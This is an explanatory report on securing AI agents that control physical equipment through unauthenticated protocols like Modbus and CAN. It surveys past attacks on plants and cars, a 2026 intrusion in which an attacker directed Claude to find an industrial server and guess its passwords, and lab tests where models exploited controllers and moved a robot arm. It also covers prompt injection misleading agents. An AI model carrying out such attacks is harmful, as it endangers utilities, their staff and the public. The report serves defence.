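# Securing AI agents that control physical equipment through protocols without authentication

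## How an agent's command reaches a machine, and why the machine obeys

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as water pumps, factory robots and car brakes. Until recently, commands on these networks came either from people at operator screens or from programs that engineers had written for one fixed job. Companies and research groups are now connecting agents as well. An agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, and some of these tools control motors or valves.

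Many control networks act on any well-formed message that reaches them because they have no authentication, or proof of who sent a message. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) states, "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level." An agent connected to such a network can operate the equipment on it, and so can any other program or person that gains access. Engineers disagree about where to put the protection between the AI model and the moving part.

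In most plants, agents do not yet operate far down this chain. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places large language models mostly in the business offices, where they may work on data exported from the control network. Several research systems already go further. One, in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), lets a language model read and change machine settings on request. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) gives agents tools that call the functions of production machines directly.

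### One command, from the agent to the valve

Suppose an operator asks an agent to raise the level setpoint of a water tank from 3.0 to 3.5 metres. A setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold. The tank has a working control loop before any agent comes into it. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, and an actuator (here the inlet valve) turns the controller's output into physical change. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed cycle. In its simplest form the calculation is

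u = K × (r − y)

where r is the setpoint, y the measured level, u the valve opening and K a constant that an engineer tunes. With K at 80 per cent per metre and the water at 3.0 metres, a new setpoint of 3.5 gives an opening of 40 per cent. By the time the water stands at 3.4 metres, the opening has shrunk to 8 per cent. Real controllers add further terms, and a real tank also loses water to its users. But whoever changes r moves the valve, without ever addressing a message to the valve.

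The operator's sentence goes first to the agent's language model, which runs in a loop. It reads the context, picks an action, receives the result and repeats until it reaches the goal. The model produces only text, so to act it needs a tool protocol, a standard by which an agent discovers and calls outside tools. The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server lists its tools and the arguments each one takes. For the tank, the model picks the tool that writes setpoints and fills in the tank and the new value. MCP has its own access rules, but they cover only the tool call, not the control message that follows.

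The agent's tool calls go to a gateway, software or hardware that translates them into control messages and can refuse them. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests such translators for three industrial protocols. The adapter for Modbus, an old and very common protocol, turns tool calls into reads and writes of numbered memory cells in the controller. An engineer can disable writes, and the adapter rejects any number too large for a cell's 16 bits. All 480 ordinary test runs succeeded, and all 210 runs with a planted fault ended in a structured error message. The tests used simulated equipment and fixed scripts in place of a language model, so they measure the translation but not the agent's judgement. The adapter's number check also covers only format. If a cell holds the water level in millimetres, the adapter accepts both 3,500 and 35,000, even though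 the second would mean a level of 35 metres.

The gateway may send the message to the supervisory system (SCADA), the software operators use to watch and command many controllers, which then passes on the new setpoint as though an operator had typed it. Or the gateway may write directly to the PLC. Either way, the setpoint is stored in the PLC's memory. On its next cycle, the PLC recomputes the valve opening and sends the result over the fieldbus, the network that links controllers, sensors and actuators. (Broadly, the term also covers the Ethernet-based successors of the early fieldbuses and the networks inside cars.) The valve opens and the water starts to rise.

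In *What is model context protocol?*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, the controls engineer Tobey Strauch expects MCP to add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, while the machine's own control loop has to finish in under 10. An agent using MCP is therefore too slow to run inside a fast loop, but it can still change the loop's target.

### The levels of a plant network

Engineers usually draw this chain as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, which a team under Theodore Williams developed at Purdue University and published in 1992. The table lists the levels and the typical AI uses from CISA's guidance, with the tank added.

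| Level | What sits there | In the tank example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, and the agent | Agents and language models for business workflows; analysis of plant data |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The archive of past levels and flows | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The SCADA screen with the setpoint on it | Early signs of equipment trouble |
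| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 0 | Field devices | The level sensor and the inlet valve | A source of training data |

When an agent on an office computer writes the tank's setpoint, it reaches from level 4 down to level 1. Whether that breaks the model depends on whether the levels describe places or functions. The automation engineer Steve Mustard, in *Excerpt #2* of his book on industrial cybersecurity, insists that they describe functions. Software may therefore move to the cloud, and data may skip levels, as long as somebody secures the link. He still requires that level 1 and below be able to run without level 2, level 2 and below without level 3, and so on. Business software may therefore work out the best setpoint, but the closed loop stays at the bottom.

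A plant designed this way can keep working if it loses its agent at any moment, but the design doesn't protect it from wrong commands. A PLC that loses contact with all the systems above it will typically keep holding the last setpoint it received, even if that setpoint was bad.

### What a Modbus message and a CAN frame carry

The PLC accepts the new setpoint because the older protocols require only that a message be correctly formed. Modicon, a maker of controllers, developed Modbus in 1979, according to Elipse's *The Modbus Protocol*, and millions of devices still use it. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) divides the general message into four parts: an address, a code for the kind of action, the data the action needs, and an error check. The message has no field for the sender. On a shared serial cable, the address identifies the device that should respond.

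The same specification includes a flow chart of how a device handles a request. The device checks that it supports the requested action, that the memory address exists and that the data value is valid. If any check fails, it returns an error code. Otherwise, it executes the request. No step checks who sent it. When Modbus moved to Ethernet, each packet gained a network address for its sender, but the sending machine fills in that address itself, so it doesn't prove where the packet came from.

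The Controller Area Network (CAN) came from the car industry. According to CAN in Automation's *History of CAN technology*, Uwe Kiencke began work on it at Bosch in 1983, and he and two colleagues presented it in Detroit in February 1986. Mercedes-Benz has used it in its high-end cars since 1991, and almost every new passenger car made in Europe now has at least one CAN network.

A CAN frame, the unit of transmission, holds an identifier, a count of data bytes, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum, along with some bits for timing and acknowledgement. In Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991), the identifier describes the frame's content, such as wheel speed or engine temperature, and not its sender. Every unit on the cable receives the frame and uses the identifier to determine whether to act on it. The identifier also sets priority, so when two units start to transmit together,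 the one sending the lower-priority frame stops.

Any unit may transmit when the line is free, and a manufacturer can add a unit without changing the hardware or software of the others. Bosch listed this flexibility as an advantage, and it was one for carmakers. But it also means that when a brake controller receives a wheel-speed frame, nothing in the frame shows whether it came from the wheel sensor or from another device that someone plugged in.

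### Checksums and cryptographic codes

Both protocols do protect their messages against damage. Bosch's introduction even promises control "with a very high level of security", and the measures that follow under the heading of safety all deal with transmission errors and defective units. (The German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, which may account for the phrase.)

CAN's checksum is a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the bits of the frame as the coefficients of a polynomial m(x), shifts them up by 15 places, divides by a fixed polynomial g(x) in arithmetic modulo 2, and appends the remainder:

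c(x) = x¹⁵ · m(x) mod g(x)

The receiver repeats the division and flags an error if the remainders differ. Bosch states that CAN's error detection catches up to five randomly scattered bit errors in a frame, every burst of errors shorter than 15 bits, and any odd number of errors. The probability of undetected corruption is below 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ times the message error rate. So if noise corrupts one frame in a thousand, fewer than one frame in 21 trillion is corrupted without being detected.

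The CAN checksum is excellent at detecting accidental damage to messages on a car's wiring, but it doesn't protect against forgery. Bosch had to publish the checksum's generator polynomial, g(x), in the specification, so anyone can compute the correct checksum for any message. A forged frame with a correct checksum passes the check every time because it contains no errors to detect.

A cryptographic code adds a secret key. The code depends on both the message and the key, so a person without the key can only guess it. A single guess at a sound n-bit code succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for 64 bits is about one in 18 quintillion. A 64-bit code would fill the entire data field of a CAN frame, leaving no room for the command. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) describes keys as the basis for both encrypting data and authenticating sender and recipient.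 Neither the Modbus message of 1979 nor the CAN frame of 1986 contains anything that depends on a secret key.

### Closed wiring, and what replaced it

Leaving out the sender made sense at the time. NIST describes early OT as isolated systems that ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. A cable ran from a control cabinet to the machines nearby, and a person who could reach the cable could usually also reach the valve and turn it by hand, so a locked door served in place of authentication. Electrical interference was the everyday threat to messages, and *Automotive Serial Controller Area Network* (Kiencke, Dais and Litschel, 1986) accordingly offered error handling for "noisy automotive environments". The devices also had little memory or computing power to spare. NIST notes that many still have too little for modern security functions, and that sometimes nobody can add more.

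Then cheap Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless links replaced the older wiring. Companies connected plants to office networks to collect production data and give engineers remote access, so people no longer had to get into the plant to send messages to its machines. The messages themselves changed little. Modbus over Ethernet carries the same action codes and data as Modbus on a serial cable, because its designers had kept them independent of the underlying medium.

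Some of these protocols have secure versions. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describe one that wraps the old packets in TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, and uses digital certificates to identify both ends. It dates only from 2018, and *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes its still limited adoption as understandable, given how long industrial equipment stays in service. NIST puts that service life at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers. A PLC installed in 2017, a year before the secure version came out, may well still be running in 2032. The age of the equipment is only part of the explanation, since secure versions of some other industrial protocols date from the early 2000s and many operators have not adopted them because of their cost and complexity.

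Cars and robots have the same weakness. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) groups unprotected CAN networks with the many industrial field devices that accept unauthenticated or weakly protected commands. It stresses that a bad command to an actuator can cause immediate, irreversible harm.

### Four properties that people run together

The term "secure communication" often lumps together four separate things. Authentication lets the PLC establish that the new setpoint came from the operator's workstation and not from a laptop plugged into a spare socket. Integrity means that nobody altered the message on its way, so 3.5 metres does not arrive as 5.3. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the message, which rarely matters for the level of a water tank but does matter for a password sent over the same cable. Authorisation determines what a known sender may do, so a trainee's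 login might be allowed to read the level but not to change the setpoint.

This confusion affects plant operators. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that many of those CISA interviewed for its February 2026 guidance took secure communication to mean encrypting everything, and so worried that they could no longer monitor their own networks. Encryption provides confidentiality, but a tank setpoint needs authentication and integrity. Message signing provides both by adding a cryptographic code, and it leaves the content readable.

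Plain Modbus supplies none of the four. Its checksum does not provide integrity, because anyone who changes the number in transit can recompute the checksum to match. An engineer also cannot add authorisation by itself, because the PLC cannot enforce a rule about the trainee's login if it cannot distinguish that login from any other source of messages.

### Where the agent's identity gets lost

The tank command starts with a good deal of information about its origin. The agent's software can record who typed the request and the whole conversation, and the MCP server can record which client program made the call. The gateway then opens its own connection to the PLC and sends a memory address and a number, without any of the information about origin.

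A Modbus message has no field for the sender's name. Newer protocols have one, but it may still not identify the agent. OPC UA, a cross-manufacturer standard for industrial data exchange, supports logins. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* gives a language model a list of OPC UA machines, the credentials for connecting to them, and functions that read and write their settings. It proposes hosting those functions centrally so that language models in different departments can use them. A valid credential from that list does not tell the machine which person made the request or which model interpreted it. If two departments hold the same credentials, their commands arrive under the same name, as would those of an intruder who had taken over either department's system.

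The PLC cannot tell an agent from an engineer, or either of them from an intruder. Signing the traffic between the gateway and the PLC would prove only that the gateway sent the command, not who originally issued it. A related limit applies when operators "wrap" old equipment by putting a gateway in front of it to authenticate traffic between parts of the network. Help Net Security notes that messages are as unprotected as before once they pass the gateway.

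*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which deals with agents that run laboratory instruments, recommends a common lock on every path that can change the state of the equipment, preferably at the closest point that agents, operator screens and scripts share. A guard inside the agent's own software can't stop another program that bypasses it. But a rule for one particular agent depends on knowing which agent sent the command, and the gateway doesn't pass that information on, so the rule has to be applied at the gateway or above it. Investigating an incident afterwards also requires a log kept at the gateway or higher to identify who a command was sent for, because the PLC can record at most that the gateway wrote a value.

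### Forged commands and mistaken agents

An outsider who has got onto the control network can forge a command that sends a bad setpoint to the PLC. An agent authorized to send commands can also send a bad setpoint, either by its own mistake or because somebody has misled it, and the bytes on the wire may be identical to those of the forged command.

Permitted senders made mistakes long before AI. NIST's catalogue of accidental threats includes an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint, and an agent might confuse metres with feet, or tank 2 with tank 12. An attacker can mislead the sender more easily when it is a language model. In prompt injection, which CISA lists as a risk, an agent reads material such as a maintenance log and wrongly treats text in it as instructions. False measurements can also mislead an agent. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how a manipulated observation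 changes the agent's objective, the new objective leads to a plausible plan, and a controller that is working correctly carries out the plan.

Authentication blocks forged commands but not those of a misled agent, because they really do come from the sender they name. A more reliable model makes fewer mistakes but doesn't stop a forger, who can send commands without touching the model. An intruder who plants text where the agent will read it is harder to classify, because this is an outsider acting through the agent's valid credentials. *Physical AI* concludes that protecting the model alone is insufficient. It also treats independent physical limits as a further boundary for when the parts upstream fail, but says they cannot replace protection against unauthorised control.

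Engineers and security agencies hold five different views on where the main protection belongs. Some would keep agents out of the control path and have them only advise the people who give the commands. Others want every control message to carry proof of who sent it, so that a device can reject messages from unknown senders. Gateway builders would check each command at the gateway, against fixed limits, before it becomes a control message. Process-safety engineers rely on a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state, in which the equipment can do no harm. Many roboticists would build safety into the robot and the model that drives it, so that dangerous commands are rare and the machine limits the damage when they occur.

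## Attacks on unauthenticated control networks in plants and cars

The short public record behind these five views contains a few attacks in which somebody caused a physical effect by sending commands over a control network, and a larger number of tests, many of them on cars. Some attackers needed only a way to send messages, because the network did not authenticate the sender. Others had already taken over a computer authorized to command the equipment, so authentication would not have stopped them.

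### Sewage, centrifuges and a substation

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Abrams and Weiss (2008) reconstruct the events in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the radio system linking the shire's 142 pumping stations, and the council had then turned him down for a job. Using a laptop, a radio and the same type of control equipment as the contractor's, he sent commands to the stations on at least 46 occasions between February and April. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel.

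Boden never worked for the council, and he needed no login because the stations acted on any correctly formed radio message. Authentication would probably have stopped him if someone had cancelled his credentials when he left the contractor. Staff spent weeks looking for faults in the installation, which was still new. Boden had to drive within radio range of his targets, and this ended the attacks in April, when police stopped his car and found the equipment inside. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

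Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in June 2010, was a far more elaborate attack, aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program probably arrived on a removable drive or a contractor's computer. It altered the logic in Siemens controllers so that centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, connect the attack with Iran's replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Their evidence is circumstantial, based on inspectors' counts and the match between the program and the plant.

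Authentication between computer and controller would have done little at Natanz, because the malicious logic came from the engineers' own computer, which would have signed it like any other message. A controller that ran only programs signed with a key kept elsewhere might have refused it. According to the industrial security consultant Ralph Langner in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the attackers chose to limit the damage. They could have wrecked many centrifuges at once but preferred slow wear that engineers would blame on the machines. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers outside the plant but caused no physical damage there, because it acted only where it found the equipment it was built to attack.

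The third case comes closest to the weakness that Modbus illustrates. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, circuit breakers opened at a transmission substation north of Kyiv, and about a fifth of the city's electricity demand went unmet for roughly an hour. Cherepanov (2017) analysed the malware, Industroyer, for the antivirus company ESET and found components for four standard industrial protocols, which the malware used much as their designers had intended. Once the intruders were on the network, the equipment could not distinguish their commands from the grid operator's.

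Staff restored the supply by switching equipment manually. Slowik (2019), then at Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, argues in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the attackers wanted much more than an hour's outage. They also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line before a fault can destroy equipment, but a programming error made the attempt fail. Had it worked, staff might have restored power to unprotected lines. Slowik infers this plan from the malware's parts and their order, and no attacker has confirmed it, but the relays would have been an odd target for someone who wanted only a brief blackout.

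### Lviv's heating and Poland's wind farms

In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating for almost two days in sub-zero weather. That July, Dragos described the malware, which it named FrostyGoop. The intruders had probably entered through an internet-facing router many months before the outage, and the heating company had not separated that part of its network from the controllers. The intruders then sent Modbus commands to the heating controllers, which began to report wrong measurements and malfunction.

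This attack depended heavily on Modbus's lack of authentication. The intruders had also installed older controller software without monitoring features, which left operators with less information about what was happening. According to Dragos, the intruders did not try to destroy the controllers, so the heating company could restore heating once it had repaired the settings. Dragos found tens of thousands of Modbus devices reachable from the internet and advised owners to monitor their networks, a service it sells. Its count does not show how many of those devices control anything important.

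The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 had a wider reach and a smaller physical effect. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. At the farms, they entered through remote-access equipment that did not require multi-factor authentication. They then used unchanged factory passwords to access control devices and damaged the devices' software.

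The grid operator lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. Mustard requires the same independence of the Purdue levels, where the lower ones must be able to run without those above. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase data, and the heat supply continued. Poland is a case of weak rather than absent authentication, since the devices required a password and the attackers knew it. It also shows that intruders can ruin control equipment at many sites without stopping the process it controls, although the owners still had to repair or replace the damaged devices.

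### Cars

Researchers demonstrated the danger of unauthenticated CAN networks in cars before criminals exploited it. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego connected a laptop to the diagnostic port under the dashboard of an ordinary production car. On a disused runway, they released the brakes and prevented the driver from applying them. They could also stop the engine and falsify the speedometer reading. Some components accepted diagnostic commands that they should have rejected while the car was moving.

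*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues at the same two universities, showed that attackers could reach a car's internal network without touching the car, over Bluetooth and over the mobile phone network. This answered an objection to the previous year's work, that somebody who can get under the dashboard can also cut the brake lines. The remote routes relied on flaws in the car's communication units. Once the researchers controlled one such unit, they could also control the brakes and the engine, because CAN does not check who sent a message.

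In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely attacked a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist drove it on a public highway near St Louis. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and made the Jeep lose drive in traffic. Later, at low speed in a car park, they disabled its brakes. A chip between the entertainment system and the CAN network should have kept the two apart, but it did not check where updates came from, so Miller and Valasek could replace its software. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile operator Sprint blocked the route through its network.

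Even then, Miller and Valasek had limited control of the car. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) reports that they could turn the steering wheel only while the car was in reverse at low speed, because the steering computer rejected parking-assistance commands in any other state. The genuine components also kept sending their own messages, and a computer that received contradictory messages might switch the function off. These checks limited what a forged message could do, even though they did not verify the sender's identity. In 2016, the two men got past them and turned the wheel at speed, using a laptop plugged into a car of the same model.

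Thieves have since exploited the same weakness. In *CAN Injection* (2023), Ken Tindell describes how they stole a Toyota RAV4 in London by connecting a small device to wiring they could reach from outside the car. Modern cars authenticate the key cryptographically, but the receiver then reports over CAN, in an unsigned frame, that a valid key is present. The thieves' device forged that frame, so the car unlocked and started without a key. Tindell recommends protecting the frames with cryptography, and he is chief technology officer of Canis Automotive Labs, which sells security technology for CAN. His explanation fits the evidence from the stolen car, whose owner, the car security researcher Ian Tabor, investigated the theft with him. The thieves needed physical access and a device made for that kind of car, but they didn't need to understand how the device worked, because sellers offered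 ready-made ones for many brands.

### Intruders who used AI in 2026

All of these attackers had expert knowledge or bought it from somebody who did. Since the end of 2025, intruders have also been getting some of it from AI models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the clearest case so far, in which an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In January, the intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, another security company, recovered material from the attacks, and Dragos examined more than 350 of the files, most of them AI-written scripts.

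The intruder had asked Claude to survey the office network. Claude picked out a server that linked the offices to industrial equipment, judged it an important target and looked for a way in, although nothing in the files suggested that the intruder had planned to attack a plant or knew much about one. The server's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

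Dragos concludes that preventive measures alone will become less effective and that utilities also need to monitor their control networks. It has a commercial reason to say so, and in Monterrey a modest preventive measure withstood the attack. Dragos also writes that the techniques were well known and that current models bring no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. But AI made the attack faster, since Claude recognised the industrial server within hours and rewrote its tools as soon as they failed. A utility therefore has less time between a break-in at the office and the first attempt on the plant.

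By August, attackers were targeting the controllers themselves. On August 19, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were finding Siemens controllers on the internet and using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring software, to read and write the controllers' memory. Many of these controllers can require a password, but the attackers looked for devices whose owners had left authentication at its default or barely configured it. The targeted models include safety controllers, the kind of device that the Triton malware attacked in 2017.

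The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation, and report no physical effect. They judge that the attackers were testing their methods on particular models and using read access to learn how each site works, so that they could disrupt it later. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) describes the activity as likely linked to reports from early August that suspected Iranian state hackers had targeted water systems in several US states. The agencies do not attribute the scripts to any country in their warning.

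The agencies write that AI has greatly reduced the skill and time an attacker needs, but their first recommendations would have made sense ten years ago: take controllers off the internet, install updates and set passwords. Benny Czarny, chief executive of OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes the problem more urgent but the answer is still to deny attackers a path to the equipment. OPSWAT sells products that do this. The agencies sell nothing and give the same advice, though they name several commercial monitoring products, including Dragos's, as examples.

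### What the laboratory tests found

Laboratory tests give a better idea of what the models can do, because the testers know how much help they gave. In the summer of 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude reproduce cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant to improve defences. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. People had first built tools that turned instructions into actions on the network. When one tool failed, Claude switched to another known method. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in showing that it helps defenders. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, was already outdated when Anthropic published the result.

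Forescout, which sells security products for networked devices, had much more difficulty. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of industrial controller, based on a flaw they had found in earlier research. They asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar model from the same manufacturer, and gave it the controller's software, analysis tools and a real device to test on. Claude succeeded only after the researchers redirected it from several failed approaches and supplied technical context it lacked. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use.

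Once it had control, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to extend the attack, and one of its attempts wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently ruined the device. Forescout concedes that, without AI, the same researcher might have done the first part faster and more cheaply, and left the controller working. An attacker can exploit the flaw before any login, so a password would not have stopped this attack, and authentication protects a controller only if the software that performs it is sound.

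The test became public around 1 September 2026, when *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported on it. The headline is generous in calling the models "frontier AI", since Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, while its own examples of frontier AI are Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The cost and amount of human help in the test are therefore closer to an upper limit for late 2026 than to a fair estimate.

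Six weeks later Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, published results with stronger models. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they adapted when something blocked them. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they also moved a robot arm within minutes.

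Eight successes in eight scenarios is a strong result, but the sample is small. If the scenarios count as independent trials with the same chance of success p, the probability of eight successes is p⁸, which is still 5 per cent when p is 0.69, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 70 per cent. Booz Allen designed the laboratory and set the goals, and it profits from the concern that such results cause. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems, and the company has introduced a product, Vellox Labs Guile, meant to mislead and disrupt AI attackers. The small sample and the commercial interest do not make the result wrong, but the models worked in an isolated laboratory with no plant staff who might notice them, and moving a robot arm is a modest physical effect.

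### Whether attackers still lack process knowledge

For years, plant engineers could reassure themselves that an intruder on the control network would not know what to do there. This argument has some merit, because an intruder who doesn't know how the PLC's program works may write values that have little or no effect. In the earlier water tank example, the inlet valve is 40 per cent open. If an intruder overwrites that value with 100, the PLC recalculates the opening on its next cycle and restores it to 40. If a cycle takes 50 milliseconds and the valve takes 30 seconds to open fully from shut, the valve will have moved by less than 0.2 per cent of its travel. A write to a memory cell that the PLC's program never reads has no effect.

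A false setpoint persists until someone corrects it, but the tank may have an overflow pipe, or a float switch wired straight to the valve, that the attacker doesn't know about. To cause a particular kind of harm, an attacker has to know which of perhaps thousands of numbers matters, what the water will do when that number changes, and what else in the plant will react. Engineers call this process knowledge. Some of it is general, such as how a protocol works or what a level controller does, and can be found in manuals and textbooks. The rest is specific to one site, such as the height of this tank and the cell that stores its level.

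The attacks before 2026 support the argument, within limits. Boden knew the pumping stations because he had helped to install the system. Stuxnet's builders must have had detailed knowledge of Natanz, and the program had nothing to damage on the other computers it infected. In Kyiv, the attackers managed to open breakers, which was the easy part of the plan, but failed at the part that required a finer understanding of the equipment. The attackers in Poland damaged devices at about 30 farms but did not stop generation.

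The Lviv attack shows that attackers can do harm without much process knowledge. Making heating controllers misbehave in January was harmful enough, and it didn't take a subtle plan. Process knowledge matters much more for destroying a centrifuge than for causing an outage.

The effort needed to learn a system protects plants better than cars. Carmakers build hundreds of thousands of the same vehicle, so one person can buy one, study it for as long as necessary and sell the result to thieves who don't understand how it works. Industrial sites vary far more. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says there may be only 12 of a given system in the world. An attacker who had to spend months learning such a system could not reuse the knowledge elsewhere, so the attack was often not worth the effort.

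Wieczorek thinks AI has removed this obstacle, because studying a rare device now costs "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". GuidePoint sells security services, and the figure is rhetorical. Forescout measured a cost of $535.74, about 180 times as high, and its session took about 170 times as long. Reading up on a device is much easier than breaking into it, but the comparison shows how far such claims can be from measurements. That cost is still trivial for a state or a criminal group. The scarcer resource in Forescout's test was the expert who repeatedly redirected Claude.

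Harry Thomas, co-founder of the industrial security firm Frenos, also told Alspach that obscurity no longer protects these systems. His company has the most direct evidence. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three of the models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent of the time. The best US model with freely downloadable weights reached 5.2 per cent, and the best foreign one reached 36.2 per cent.

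The scores vary widely, and because Frenos has not named the models, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability or refused to help. The results may also understate what an attacker could get, since Thomas says the researchers guided the models with a fairly simple setup and a better one might have raised the scores. But nobody carried out the plans the models produced, and a plan that looks complete can still fail because of a float switch that the target information left out. The testers also gave the models that information, whereas a real intruder has to collect it.

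An attacker's lack of general process knowledge no longer protects a plant much. In Monterrey the intruder had almost none, and Claude supplied enough to identify the right server. Attackers still need site-specific knowledge, but they can gather it once they are inside, and those who targeted Siemens controllers were already reading the controllers for that purpose. Thomas told Sabin that AI does not run out of patience, and a model can watch a process for weeks and compare thousands of changing values with the manuals. Nobody has yet published a test in which a model learned an unfamiliar, running process by itself and then caused a chosen kind of damage to it. Booz Allen's robot arm test comes closest, but an arm moves when commanded, so there is little process to misunderstand.

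The protection is also weaker in a plant that has connected its own agent. To make the agent useful, somebody has to tell it what the plant's numbers mean, for instance by labeling a tool as the one that sets the level of tank 2. An intruder who takes over the agent gets the same tools and the site-specific knowledge in their labels. On a bare Modbus network, the intruder would find only numbered memory cells.

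## The case for keeping agents out of the control path

If a plant gives its agent no way to send commands, an intruder who takes over the agent cannot send any either. On this view, agents may study the plant and give advice, but only people change anything. Its main supporters are nine government agencies from seven countries: the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A language model can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer, which in a plant can lead to damaged equipment or unsafe conditions. The agencies also ask owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, partly for safety and partly because AI systems may respond too slowly.

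The agencies advise limiting active control by AI but do not forbid it. They urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them, but they also describe safeguards for plants where AI updates the control logic anyway. The guidance is voluntary. In its announcement, NSA (2025) advised owners to push data to a separate AI system only "where appropriate".

In May 2026, six of the nine agencies took a stricter position on agents in general. Their joint paper, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. Controlling the valves of a chemical plant is unlikely to count as a low-risk task. But the paper also recommends introducing agents in phases, with more autonomy as operators learn how they behave, so the agencies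 have not ruled out a larger role later.

### From the tank to the agent and back

Suppose again that the water tank's level setpoint should rise from 3.0 to 3.5 metres. In the agencies' design, a historian (the plant's archive of past readings) inside the control network collects levels and flows from the PLC and sends a copy out of the network on its own schedule. Under this arrangement, which CISA calls a push-based architecture, the AI system never has lasting access to the control network.

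The copy goes to a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network between the plant and the offices. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with seven of the same partners, recommends a second historian there, fed over a one-way link. Office systems log in to the second historian and never query the first, and the agent does the same. For instance, it finds that the tank runs low on Saturday mornings and recommends a setpoint of 3.5 metres.

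That recommendation enters the plant's normal change process, in which staff plan, approve and record any change to the equipment. An engineer checks the agent's reasons. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, so the engineer may also read the level from a gauge on the tank. If the engineer agrees, an operator types 3.5 on the SCADA screen. The PLC receives the same Modbus message the agent would have sent, but a person sent it and the change record shows who approved it. The next readings reach the copy, where the agent can check whether the level rose.

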